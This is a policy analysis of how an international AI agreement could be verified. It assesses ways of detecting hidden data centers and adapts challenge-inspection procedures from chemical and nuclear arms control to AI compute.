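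### How good is the 10 MW threshold?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW if nobody has tried to hide them. They base this figure on the argument about cooling and on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They say the classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

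These results fit quite different detection thresholds. Clymer's sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold might be 4 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, since a classifier that recognized half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen.

The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret too, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many sites it is based on. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook another building for a data center. In a national search, that error rate could matter more than the number of sites. If the classifier checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand false suspects, and visiting them all at 20 visits a year would take 50 years.

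Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that if sites were deliberately concealed, nobody could rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. So 10 MW is probably the size at which outside researchers would notice a data center that nobody is hiding. It would be a mistake for an agreement to treat it as the size above which cheating is impossible.

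As with a ceiling in megawatts, more computing will fit under this threshold as chips improve. At Google's Omaha site today, 10 MW of computing equipment provides about 8,400 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW, or about 23,000 for each 10 MW. Even if satellites kept finding every data center above 10 MW, the largest one they might miss would have nearly three times the computing power in two years.

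### Underwater and underground sites

Some people worry that a state could put a data center where satellites cannot see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW. That is more than 600 times the power of the module Microsoft ran off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020.

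One paper concludes that an undeclared underwater data center would be hard to find once it was running. Satellites would probably not detect its heat, and underwater microphones might need to be within 5 to 20 kilometers of it, which would usually mean entering the other country's territorial waters. Even at that range, the hum of its transformers would resemble the noise from ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

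Such a site would be easiest to find during construction and repair. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables the site would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find those that stop broadcasting. Large training runs also need constant repairs by hand, so vessels would probably have to keep returning. If the state had finished building before the agreement began, inspectors would have missed the construction activity, which is the clearest signal.

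Teague and colleagues consider an underwater site much less likely than one underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building. Underground and industrial sites would be far easier to maintain, and their construction attracts less attention, though they may be easier to detect once they are running. The distances and temperatures in the paper are rough calculations without field tests, so the ranking of the three options is more useful than any single number.

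Teague and colleagues also suggest that the parties could agree to seabed microphones or regular surveys by underwater drones, and that a refusal would look suspicious. A refusal by the US or China might not look very suspicious, though, because both have missile submarines to protect, and either navy would object to foreign microphones near its bases even if its government had no hidden chips.

At underground sites, vibration sensors can detect construction or machinery such as cooling compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten note that these sensors have to be close to the suspected site and that damping could weaken the signal. The sensors can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they are not practical for searching a whole country.

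### Electricity records

Most businesses use less electricity at night, but a data center draws nearly the same amount at all hours. A utility would notice a customer with a constant load of 10 MW, though it might not know what the customer was doing, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. A 1 MW load could also be a large hotel or refrigerated warehouse, and a 0.1 MW data center would not stand out among millions of customers.

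The inspecting state would also have to obtain the records. State companies own China's grid, so the government suspected of cheating would control the evidence. That government could also power the site from a dedicated plant that doesn't appear in any utility's records. Scher and Thiergart point out that some American naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW.

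A private power plant can itself be visible in satellite images. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers used public satellite images to find the gas turbines and batteries that supply Colossus 2, a huge xAI data center near Memphis. Electricity data are most useful when combined with such images. If satellite images narrow the search to 1,000 buildings and only 5 percent of those have a constant load of the right size, inspectors with both kinds of data would have 50 buildings to consider.

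### Chips, suppliers and money

An investigator can also look for a data center by tracing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China and about 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Most of these chips are presumably used for ordinary commercial work.

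Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the remaining chips and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips could fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. The total number of chips is also an estimate, and if it were 5 percent too low, another million chips would be uncounted.

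Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it already had them. Making AI chips takes fewer than 20 factories, and these are hard to hide. But most data centers have nothing to do with AI, and some run classified government networks that neither side would want to open without a good reason. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could follow random samples from the factory until the chips are destroyed.

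In principle, a chip registry can help detect undeclared sites of any size, since it can reveal a shortfall of a hundred chips as well as one of a hundred thousand. But it may miss chips made before the registry began, as well as computing obtained through smuggling, foreign cloud rental or hidden chip production. Even an accurate registry may show only that chips are missing. The inspecting state would then have a strong reason to demand an inspection but would not know which building to name.

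Suppliers may know the location of an undeclared data center because they deliver its chillers, transformers and backup generators. Baker and colleagues propose using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents to look for hidden sites. This should work best for large orders of unusual equipment, since a 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital. Suppliers that depend on the state may also not tell the truth.

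Spending can also reveal a data center. At the earlier price of $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million. A private company would find that hard to hide from an auditor, but either country's military could spread it across several budgets. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining many weak signs that point to the same place, such as shell companies, split orders of server equipment, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements.

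Many of the databases listed as examples in the post cover the United States, including federal electricity statistics and a survey of building permits. China could use them to monitor the United States, but American analysts would have less data on China. The United States would probably have to rely more on satellites and secret sources, and might want stronger inspection rights to compensate.

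### Whistleblowers and interviews

People can reveal a site of any size if enough of them know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on its Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

The chance that an insider exposes a secret data center depends on how many people know about it and how likely each is to inform the other side. If 287 people each had an independent 1 percent chance of informing during the project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. With 50 carefully chosen people and a 0.1 percent chance for each, it would be 5 percent. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but harsh penalties would lower them. Using AI for more of the engineering would also reduce the number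 of people who have to know.

Baker and colleagues propose formal whistleblower programs to improve these odds. Employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told inspectors, so they could recognize false statements. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make the employees harder to silence. The program could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. The host government would have to consent to all this, and the agreement would have to protect whistleblowing, which either country might otherwise punish as espionage.

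Inspectors can arrange meetings with the staff of declared data centers, but they have no list of staff at undeclared ones. A report of an undeclared site would have to come from someone who volunteers the information, or from someone in the declared industry who has noticed colleagues or equipment disappearing.

Interviews are also limited, because inspectors ask only about a narrow, agreed set of subjects. They compare the answers, since people who are lying together may contradict each other. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Interviews at declared sites could still produce leads. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development or to the design and production of chips. If several specialists had left a declared laboratory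 and nobody could explain where they worked now, the inspecting state would have reason to investigate.

### Espionage

National intelligence agencies need no permission and can look for all these signs at once. They recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computer networks. Intercepting a data center's communications is of limited use because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the site's external traffic as modest and intermittent, and a state could disconnect the site. Agencies would probably learn more from the people who planned the site or from its suppliers' computers.

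Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. In September 2009, for example, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Inspectors first visited the following month, more than two years before the plant began enriching uranium. Intelligence agencies had found the plant even though it was underground and designed for only about 3,000 centrifuges.

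The same method can also produce false alarms, as it did in Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British intelligence agencies were convinced that Iraq had hidden weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors visited sites these agencies had suggested and found no such weapons at any of them. An AI agreement would have to survive such false alarms.

No one has published an estimate of the smallest data center that American or Chinese intelligence could find, and the people best placed to make one would be unlikely to publish it. This uncertainty makes it harder for each government to judge whether the agreement is safe, but it may also deter cheating, since neither can be sure what the other knows.

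### What a site at the limit could train

Ten thousand H100-equivalents are roughly what a data center could hold before its cooling made it conspicuous. With an H100's top speed taken as 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a year at 40 percent utilization gives:

10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about six times the estimate for GPT-4 and three times the figure for Llama 3.1, but well below the estimate for Grok 3, which is almost two years old. The Omaha site could do the same work in about 18 days. The compute used to train frontier models is also likely to keep growing. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of chips used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites estimates that a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. If the legal industry kept growing like this, one hidden site of 10,000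 chips would keep falling further behind.

The comparison changes if the agreement caps legal training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with such a cap, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The hidden site would pass the lowest cap in three days and the next in a month, but would need eight years to reach the highest. Under a cap of 10²⁵, its one-year run would be twelve times the legal maximum. A strict agreement therefore makes small hidden sites, which are the hardest to find, much more valuable.

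Some proposals set much lower thresholds for monitoring or licensing. Of the two proposals with a 10²⁷ ceiling, one would require a license for a cluster of about 100 H100-equivalents and the other for about 1,000. The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would require monitoring from 16 H100s. Satellites are unlikely to detect clusters this small, so enforcing these rules would depend almost entirely on chip records and information from people.

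Better training methods add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could in two years match one that takes about 10²⁷ today. A covert program might not learn of every improvement, especially if companies stopped publishing them, but it would probably benefit from some.

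### Many small sites

A state could instead link 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, as in the earlier example. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. That is below the threshold for reliable satellite detection. Exchanging data over long distances would slow training. If training took 30 percent longer as a result, as Scher and Thiergart suppose for illustration, the sites could still perform nearly 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

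Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, but it used its own fast network. It is less clear how well training this way would work over connections slow enough to escape attention. Scher and Thiergart expect it to become practical for a state willing to pay the extra cost.

More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If the other side had a 5 percent chance of finding any one site, and the chances were independent, it would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The chances are probably not independent for satellites, since a building design that escapes notice once may do so 20 times. Independence is a more reasonable assumption for whistleblowers, because every site needs its own technicians and deliveries.

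The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organization that favors an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that under strict limits, an illegal network would need tens of thousands of small nodes that technicians would have to visit. The argument also depends on the parties having located nearly all existing chips at the start, which would leave few for such a network.

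The inspecting state might still find only one of the 20 sites. Inspectors who got inside would see 5,000 undeclared chips, possibly too few to exceed the agreement's limit on training. They would then have to work out whether these chips had been used together with chips at other sites, and where those sites were.

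## How a challenge inspection works

A state that suspects a violation in a particular building needs to get inspectors inside before the other side can remove the evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for doing this. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members, including the United States and China. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. Most are routine visits to declared plants, but any member may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory.

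Article IX of the treaty creates this right, and Part X of its Verification Annex sets the timetable. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site has the official American copies, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. No real inspection has followed this timetable, but it is the closest thing negotiators of an AI agreement would have to a detailed design.

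### From request to report

The treaty encourages the two states to talk before either requests an inspection. A state asked about its compliance has 10 days to answer. The other state may skip this step, and would want to if 10 days would give the first state enough time to empty the building.

The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. It names the suspected state, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, and the rule it thinks that state has broken. It must also supply the information behind its suspicion, but the treaty sets no standard of proof, and the Director-General checks only that the request is complete.

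*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts worked through a hypothetical case. The evidence was a worker's claim to an American doctor that his factory made poison gas, an intercepted phone call mentioning a shortage of certain chemicals, and infrared images showing unusual activity at night. None of these would prove much by itself. A request to inspect a suspected hidden data center would probably rest on a similar mix of satellite images, purchase records and an informant's account.

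The drafters made a challenge inspection unusually hard to block. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may vote, and stopping the inspection takes three quarters of all the members, which Tucker puts at 31 of 41. An absent member therefore in effect helps the inspection go ahead. For most other decisions of substance, the Council needs a two-thirds majority in favor, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

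The inspected state must learn the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. No citizen of either state may be on the team. From then on, the inspected state can take quite a long time without breaking any rule:

| Hours after the inspectors land, at the latest | What happens at an undeclared site |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The inspected state learns the location |
| 12 | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave |
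| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves |
| 108 | The inspectors get access inside the requested perimeter |
| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The long gap before entry allows for a dispute over the perimeter. The requesting state draws a line around the site, at least 10 meters outside any building. If the inspected state rejects this line, it must propose another that encloses all of the first. The two sides may then argue at the site for up to 72 hours, after which the inspected state's line becomes final, but that state must still provide access to the area inside the original line. Tucker's experts thought a state might want the larger area to keep inspectors away from a sensitive building while they wait, or to have more places to hide things.

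A state that used all the time allowed in a challenge inspection would admit the inspectors five days after learning which site they would visit. For most declared facilities, the limits are 24 hours to reach the site and 3 hours for a briefing. Access is slower at undeclared sites, even though surprise matters more there, because owners who have never hosted inspectors need time to work out what they must protect.

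Exit monitoring is supposed to keep the evidence in place during the delay. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered the first stage, in which the inspected state keeps its own record of vehicles, "utterly lacking in credibility". When the inspectors take over, they may log, photograph and film the traffic and inspect departing vehicles, though the inspected state can limit what they see. They may not search people or private cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums.

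Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours. It can interview staff, read records and take samples, under managed access. Time is short even for basic tasks. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could analyze at most about seven samples on site.

The requesting state may send an observer. The inspected state can refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. In a British trial inspection, the person playing the observer had instructions to collect intelligence. When his hosts confined him to a small room, he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding something.

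The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the end of the inspection. It must describe how much access they received as well as what they found. The Executive Council then considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. If the requesting state did, the Council may consider making it pay some of the costs.

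### Why no state has ever requested one

No OPCW member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the organization's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none appears to have done so since. Yet the United States has accused Iran of violations for more than two decades without asking for an inspection there.

*Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, gives two main reasons a government might not request a challenge inspection: the accused state might refuse entry, and it might retaliate by demanding inspections of its accuser. Tucker adds that a request could expose the intelligence sources behind it. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) confirms that the organization's staff cannot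 start an investigation themselves, so the decision stays with governments.

Governments also had easier options. Trapp describes how the OPCW avoided calling missing declarations and similar failures non-compliance, and offered the state help instead. After suspected chemical attacks, members have used improvised missions, including in Britain and Ukraine. A country that has been attacked can invite inspectors to its own territory and give them samples without the attacker's permission. An AI agreement would have no equivalent, because a secret training run leaves no victim in another country with evidence to hand over. The parties might therefore need challenge inspections more than members of the chemical treaty have.

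Some people think the right to challenge inspections has gone unused because it deters violations. John Bolton, then the American under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in January 2002 that the inspections deter would-be violators. On this view, a government will not start a program in a building it might have to open within days, so no one needs to request an inspection. Others think the right no longer has any practical force. Officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that it would lose its credibility unless somebody used it soon.

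Syria is the hardest case for the first reading. It joined the treaty in 2013 and declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may also have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared weapons since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The possibility of a challenge inspection did not make Assad give these up. The United States and its allies had not requested one when they bombed Syrian targets in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have done so instead of bombing.

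The view that challenge inspections are a dead letter therefore fits the known violators better. It may not fit governments that considered a program and decided against it, since they would have left no record. But deterrence depends on governments believing that someone will eventually request an inspection, and those with serious accusations keep using other means. In November 2026 Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

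Years without a request have also left practical gaps. By the OPCW's count in May 2025, 51 members had not named a point of entry and 107 had not provided radio frequencies for inspectors to use. The organization has no aircraft of its own. It now lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because of unpaid American dues, and its head has announced a pause in operations for December. A two-party agreement could settle visas, airports and aircraft in advance much more easily, but both governments would still have to keep paying for a service they might not use for decades.

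### Nuclear inspections with and without an accusation

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which followed the discoveries in Iraq, allows a more routine kind of short-notice visit called complementary access. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency makes more than a hundred such visits in a typical year.

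These visits are common partly because the agency requests them, so no government has to accuse another and there is nobody obvious to retaliate against. The agency must give its reasons, and when it has found an inconsistency, it usually lets the state explain first. Most visits are to places the state has declared, such as uranium mines, closed facilities and buildings on a nuclear site. The agency can also request access to other locations, but only to take environmental samples, and a state that cannot provide access may offer an alternative.

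An AI agreement could copy the two-hour rule at declared data centers. Inspectors who came to read the meters could then ask to see a warehouse next door. The rule would make it risky to hide chips on the same campus, as Iraq hid some of its nuclear work at Tuwaitha, but it would not give inspectors access to an undeclared building in another province.

The IAEA can demand a special inspection of such a place. FDD notes that a state cannot legally refuse one, but it reads the chemical treaty as allowing refusal. Article IX of that treaty in fact obliges members to permit challenge inspections. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the chemical treaty, can force its way in. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, which suggests that a legal duty may do little to secure access.

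North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. The agency's samples suggested that it had done so more than once. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear center that looked like stores for the resulting waste. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded access to both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work. The agency's board looked at the photographs and backed Blix. In March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

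North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program, but the deal postponed inspections of the two disputed sites for years, and inspectors never reached them. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The demand for an inspection was useful even though North Korea refused it, because the refusal persuaded other governments that North Korea had lied. Those governments then judged a freeze to be worth more than the inspection. An American or Chinese refusal would leave even fewer options. The IAEA could report North Korea to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China could each veto Council action against themselves.

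### Near-unlimited access in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had far stronger powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. It was responsible for eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and it helped the IAEA with the nuclear program. The Security Council gave the inspectors the right of immediate access to any place, record or vehicle. They had their own helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. Iraq had little choice but to accept, because it had lost the war and was under heavy sanctions.

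Iraq obstructed the inspectors anyway. In June 1991, guards kept a nuclear team out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib for three days, and the equipment inside disappeared. Two days later, at Fallujah, inspectors were close enough to the gate to photograph trucks leaving with electromagnets from the secret enrichment program. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks got away, but the photographs, which inspectors could take without entering the site, helped force Iraq to admit the program.

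UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, but its experience with biological weapons was more mixed. Inspectors first visited Al Hakam, the main production plant, in 1991 and could not prove its purpose, because much of its equipment also had civilian uses. Later evidence against Iraq came partly from suppliers' records, which showed that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to the program in 1995. Inspectors at a data center would face a similar problem, since the same racks can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

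The commission's reputation collapsed after American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used it as cover for espionage. The Washington Post wrote that American agents had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote camera system, without its knowledge, to listen to Iraqi military communications. Iraq had made such accusations for years. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return under UNSCOM's name. The UN hired inspectors for UNSCOM's successor as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments.

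The eavesdropping equipment in this case was in a permanent monitoring system, so the case is at least as much a problem for continuous metering as for challenge inspections, whose opponents often cite it. If American intelligence could hide a receiver in a UN camera system, Chinese security officials will want to take every American meter apart, and American officials will want to do the same to Chinese devices.

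### Challenge inspections in AI proposals

Proposals for AI agreements adopt the idea of a challenge inspection but add little to the procedure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests short-notice inspections in response to suspicions and compares them to the OPCW's challenge inspections, though the OPCW has never conducted one. According to the paper, inspectors could assess a data center's size, but a visit could probably reveal an unauthorized training run only if the chips kept activity logs. A state that builds a hidden site would have no reason to install chips with such logs, or to leave the logs switched on.

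*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes challenge inspections to settle suspicions about particular places, combined with monitoring of data center equipment purchases. At declared sites, it also proposes searching rooms that supposedly contain no chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists challenge inspections among the ways to locate chips, together with supply-chain tracking, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Its limit of 16 H100-equivalents at unmonitored sites would make inspections much easier, because inspectors would only have to count chips. A third server with eight H100s would be a violation regardless of what it had been used for. Under a higher limit, inspectors might also have to show that several small sites had worked together.

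A low limit also has a drawback, because 16 chips are easy to move. The two servers that hold them fit in a van, and the chips alone would fit in the trunk of a private car, which inspectors under the chemical treaty could not search.

### How much notice would be tolerable

Notice is tolerable if most of the evidence is still there when the inspectors arrive. For a hidden site of 10,000 H100s, a rough estimate is possible. The site would have 1,250 servers of eight chips, each weighing about 130 kilograms, or some 160 tonnes in all. About a dozen large trucks could carry them. Suppose that two people with a lift need half an hour to disconnect a server, slide it out of the rack and take it to a truck. The whole job then takes:

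1,250 servers × 0.5 hours = 625 crew-hours

The half hour is an assumption, and a practiced crew that cut the cables instead of unplugging them might need much less. The share of servers gone depends on the number of crews and on how soon somebody outside starts to watch the exits:

| Hours from notice until someone watches the exits | 10 crews | 25 crews | 100 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 8% | 32% |
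| 6 | 10% | 24% | 96% |
| 12 | 19% | 48% | All |
| 24 | 38% | 96% | All |
| 48 | 77% | All | All |

Under the chemical treaty's timetable, inspectors might not reach the fence until 48 hours after the notice. Thirteen crews working around the clock could empty the building by then, so the timetable would be nearly useless against a prepared violator with an AI site this size.

The far right column is probably too pessimistic. A hundred crews means 200 people at a time, and a state hiding a site would rather not involve so many. It could send soldiers, but they would also know about the site. However, newer equipment is quicker to move. Each of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes and provides roughly 180 H100-equivalents, so fewer than 60 would match the whole site. Workers could wheel them out after draining the cooling lines.

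If 25 crews removed chips for six hours before anyone was watching the exits, about 7,600 of the 10,000 chips would still be in the building. That would be ample evidence, so six hours looks like a reasonable target for starting to watch the exits. If the exits were watched well, entry could wait another day or two, which would give the inspected state time to protect its secrets.

The INF Treaty came fairly close to this. The inspecting state did not have to name the site until its team had landed. The inspected state then had one hour to stop removing missiles and related equipment from the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The nine-hour limit would be hard to meet in Tibet or Alaska but feasible in most places with enough electricity for 10,000 chips. Satellites or aircraft could watch the roads as soon as notice was given, unless clouds blocked the view. If the agreement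 also included continuous metering, inspectors might already be in the country, and some could leave for the site at once.

A team that arrived late would still find traces. The site would have large transformers, heavy switchgear, chillers, pumps, wide pipes and probably backup generators. Nobody could remove all this in two days without cranes, which a satellite might see. The network would be the best clue, because a cryptocurrency mine uses as much electricity but doesn't need so many fast links between machines. Each server in an AI cluster typically has eight such links to the rest of the cluster, which makes 10,000 cables before counting those between the switches.

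These traces would show what the building could hold, but not what the chips had computed or where they had gone. Chemical and nuclear inspectors can test for residues of the materials themselves, but AI chips leave nothing comparable. Iran, for example, renovated a workshop in Tehran in 2003 before it let the IAEA take samples there, and the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. The inspected state could also fill the empty racks with ordinary servers and claim that the building had always been a government data center. Delivery records and interviews might expose the lie, but inspectors would have only 84 hours to check them.

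One remedy is to require each state to declare every building with the power, cooling and cabling for more than an agreed number of chips. An undeclared building of this kind would be a violation even if it held no chips. The list would then include many commercial buildings without AI chips, and both governments would have more that they wanted to keep off it.

Even a successful evacuation would disrupt a covert program. The chips would be unusable until they were installed in another building with enough power, and moving them would give whistleblowers and satellites another chance to expose the program. But if training had already finished, the model could be on a portable drive. The site in the earlier example needed a year to perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, so an inspection in the second month would stop most of that work. An inspection in the thirteenth month would be too late to stop any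 of it, even if every server was still there.

### Who could stop an abusive request

The chemical treaty relies on uninvolved members to reject abusive requests. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no such members. If neither party could vote, nobody would be left to judge a request, and if both could vote and had to agree, the inspected state could veto every inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has this problem because its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China. More members could join later, but the two governments might not accept a vote by states that depend on one of them for trade or defense.

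The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had an eight-member commission made up of Iran, the European Union and six other states, including the United States and China. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspect site within 14 days, the commission had seven more days to settle the matter, and Iran then had three days to comply. A decision needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block it. The whole process could take 24 days. That may be acceptable for uranium, which leaves residues, but ten crews could empty the 10,000-chip site several times in that period.

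A small standing panel of technical experts from other countries could decide faster. The inspectors would travel while the panel reviewed the request, and to avoid a deadlock, the inspection would go ahead unless the panel rejected it within, say, two hours. The panel would need to see some of the evidence, which neither intelligence service would want to share. The panel could instead answer a narrower question, such as whether the named building is large enough and has enough power for the suspected chips. That would stop a request to search a submarine or the president's office, but not a well-chosen request for an air base with a large computer room.

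The other option is to skip screening and limit the number of requests. With a quota of, for example, five challenge inspections a year, a state that used one to spy would have only four left for real suspicions. The INF Treaty worked this way at listed sites. A quota limits the harm without requiring anyone to judge motives, but a violator with 20 hidden sites would also know that most of them are safe for the year.

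The penalty for an abusive inspection would probably have to be the loss of future inspections, since neither country would care much about having to pay for the inspection. Someone would still have to decide whether abuse had occurred. An empty building would not prove it, because the requesting state may have been wrong in good faith, or the servers may have been moved the night before. A panel could look for clearer signs, such as inspectors who spent their time photographing aircraft. It could take weeks to do this, because there would no longer be a risk of evidence being removed from the site.

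## What inspectors could check at a military site

Inspectors at an air base would only have to determine whether it contains more AI computing than the agreement allows at an undeclared site. They would not have to find out what the base is for or what its computers have been calculating, so the inspected state could hide nearly everything else.

A suspected 10 MW installation could run between 7,500 and 10,000 H100s, depending on how much of the power goes to other equipment. Because it would need so much power and cooling, inspectors could clear many buildings by showing that they lack enough of one or the other, without seeing any computers. Confirming a violation would require a much closer inspection.

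### What a visit could give away

On the drive from the gate, inspectors could count aircraft and see which ones carry weapons. They could read unit names on door signs and tell roughly how many people work there from the car park at shift change. They could infer something about how the base communicates from its antennas, and a receiver hidden in an inspector's bag could record the base's signals. Someone planning an attack would like to know how thick a bunker's walls are, where its air intakes are and whether it depends on a single transformer.

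A state can also reveal secrets through its choice of which rooms to close to inspectors. If it closes only one room out of forty, the inspectors learn which one matters. Closing ten, most of them with nothing important inside, would hide that room better but leave the inspectors with more doubts to settle. Even a legal amount of computing may be a military secret, because it hints at how much code-breaking or weapons design goes on at the base.

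### Five checks, from the fence to the chips

No arms control treaty has a procedure for finding AI chips. Under such a procedure, inspectors could start outside the fence and go further in only while doubt remained. Rough engineering estimates show what each check could prove about a 10 MW installation.

From the perimeter, inspectors could take infrared pictures, listen for cooling fans and look at the power lines. If the building is cooled by air that warms by 10°C on its way through, the fans must move more than 800 cubic meters per second. A cold, quiet building would be good evidence that no such installation was running. But the operator could switch the chips off for the visit, or put the heat into a river, which would warm by only about 0.02°C if it carried 100 cubic meters per second.

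Inspectors could clamp sensors around the cables that bring electricity into the building. A 10 MW load at 10,000 volts draws nearly 600 amperes through each of three cables. Because this reading shows only present use, inspectors should also check the capacity of the transformers and cables, which stays the same when the chips are off. If everything that supplies the building can deliver only 2 MW, the inspection could end there, provided the inspectors are sure they have found every cable and generator. Diesel generators could make up the difference, but to supply 10 MW they would burn about 60,000 liters of fuel a day, roughly two tanker trucks.

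In the cooling plant, inspectors could strap a flow meter and two thermometers to the outside of a pipe and calculate the heat:

heat removed (MW) = water flow (cubic meters per second) × temperature rise (°C) × 4.2

Removing 10 MW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 0.24 cubic meters of water a second, which requires a pipe about 35 centimeters wide. If the heat removed matches the electricity supplied, the power is going to equipment inside the building rather than, for example, to ships at a pier. The rated capacity of the chillers and pumps also limits how much heat the cooling system can remove, and inspectors can check that capacity even when everything is off.

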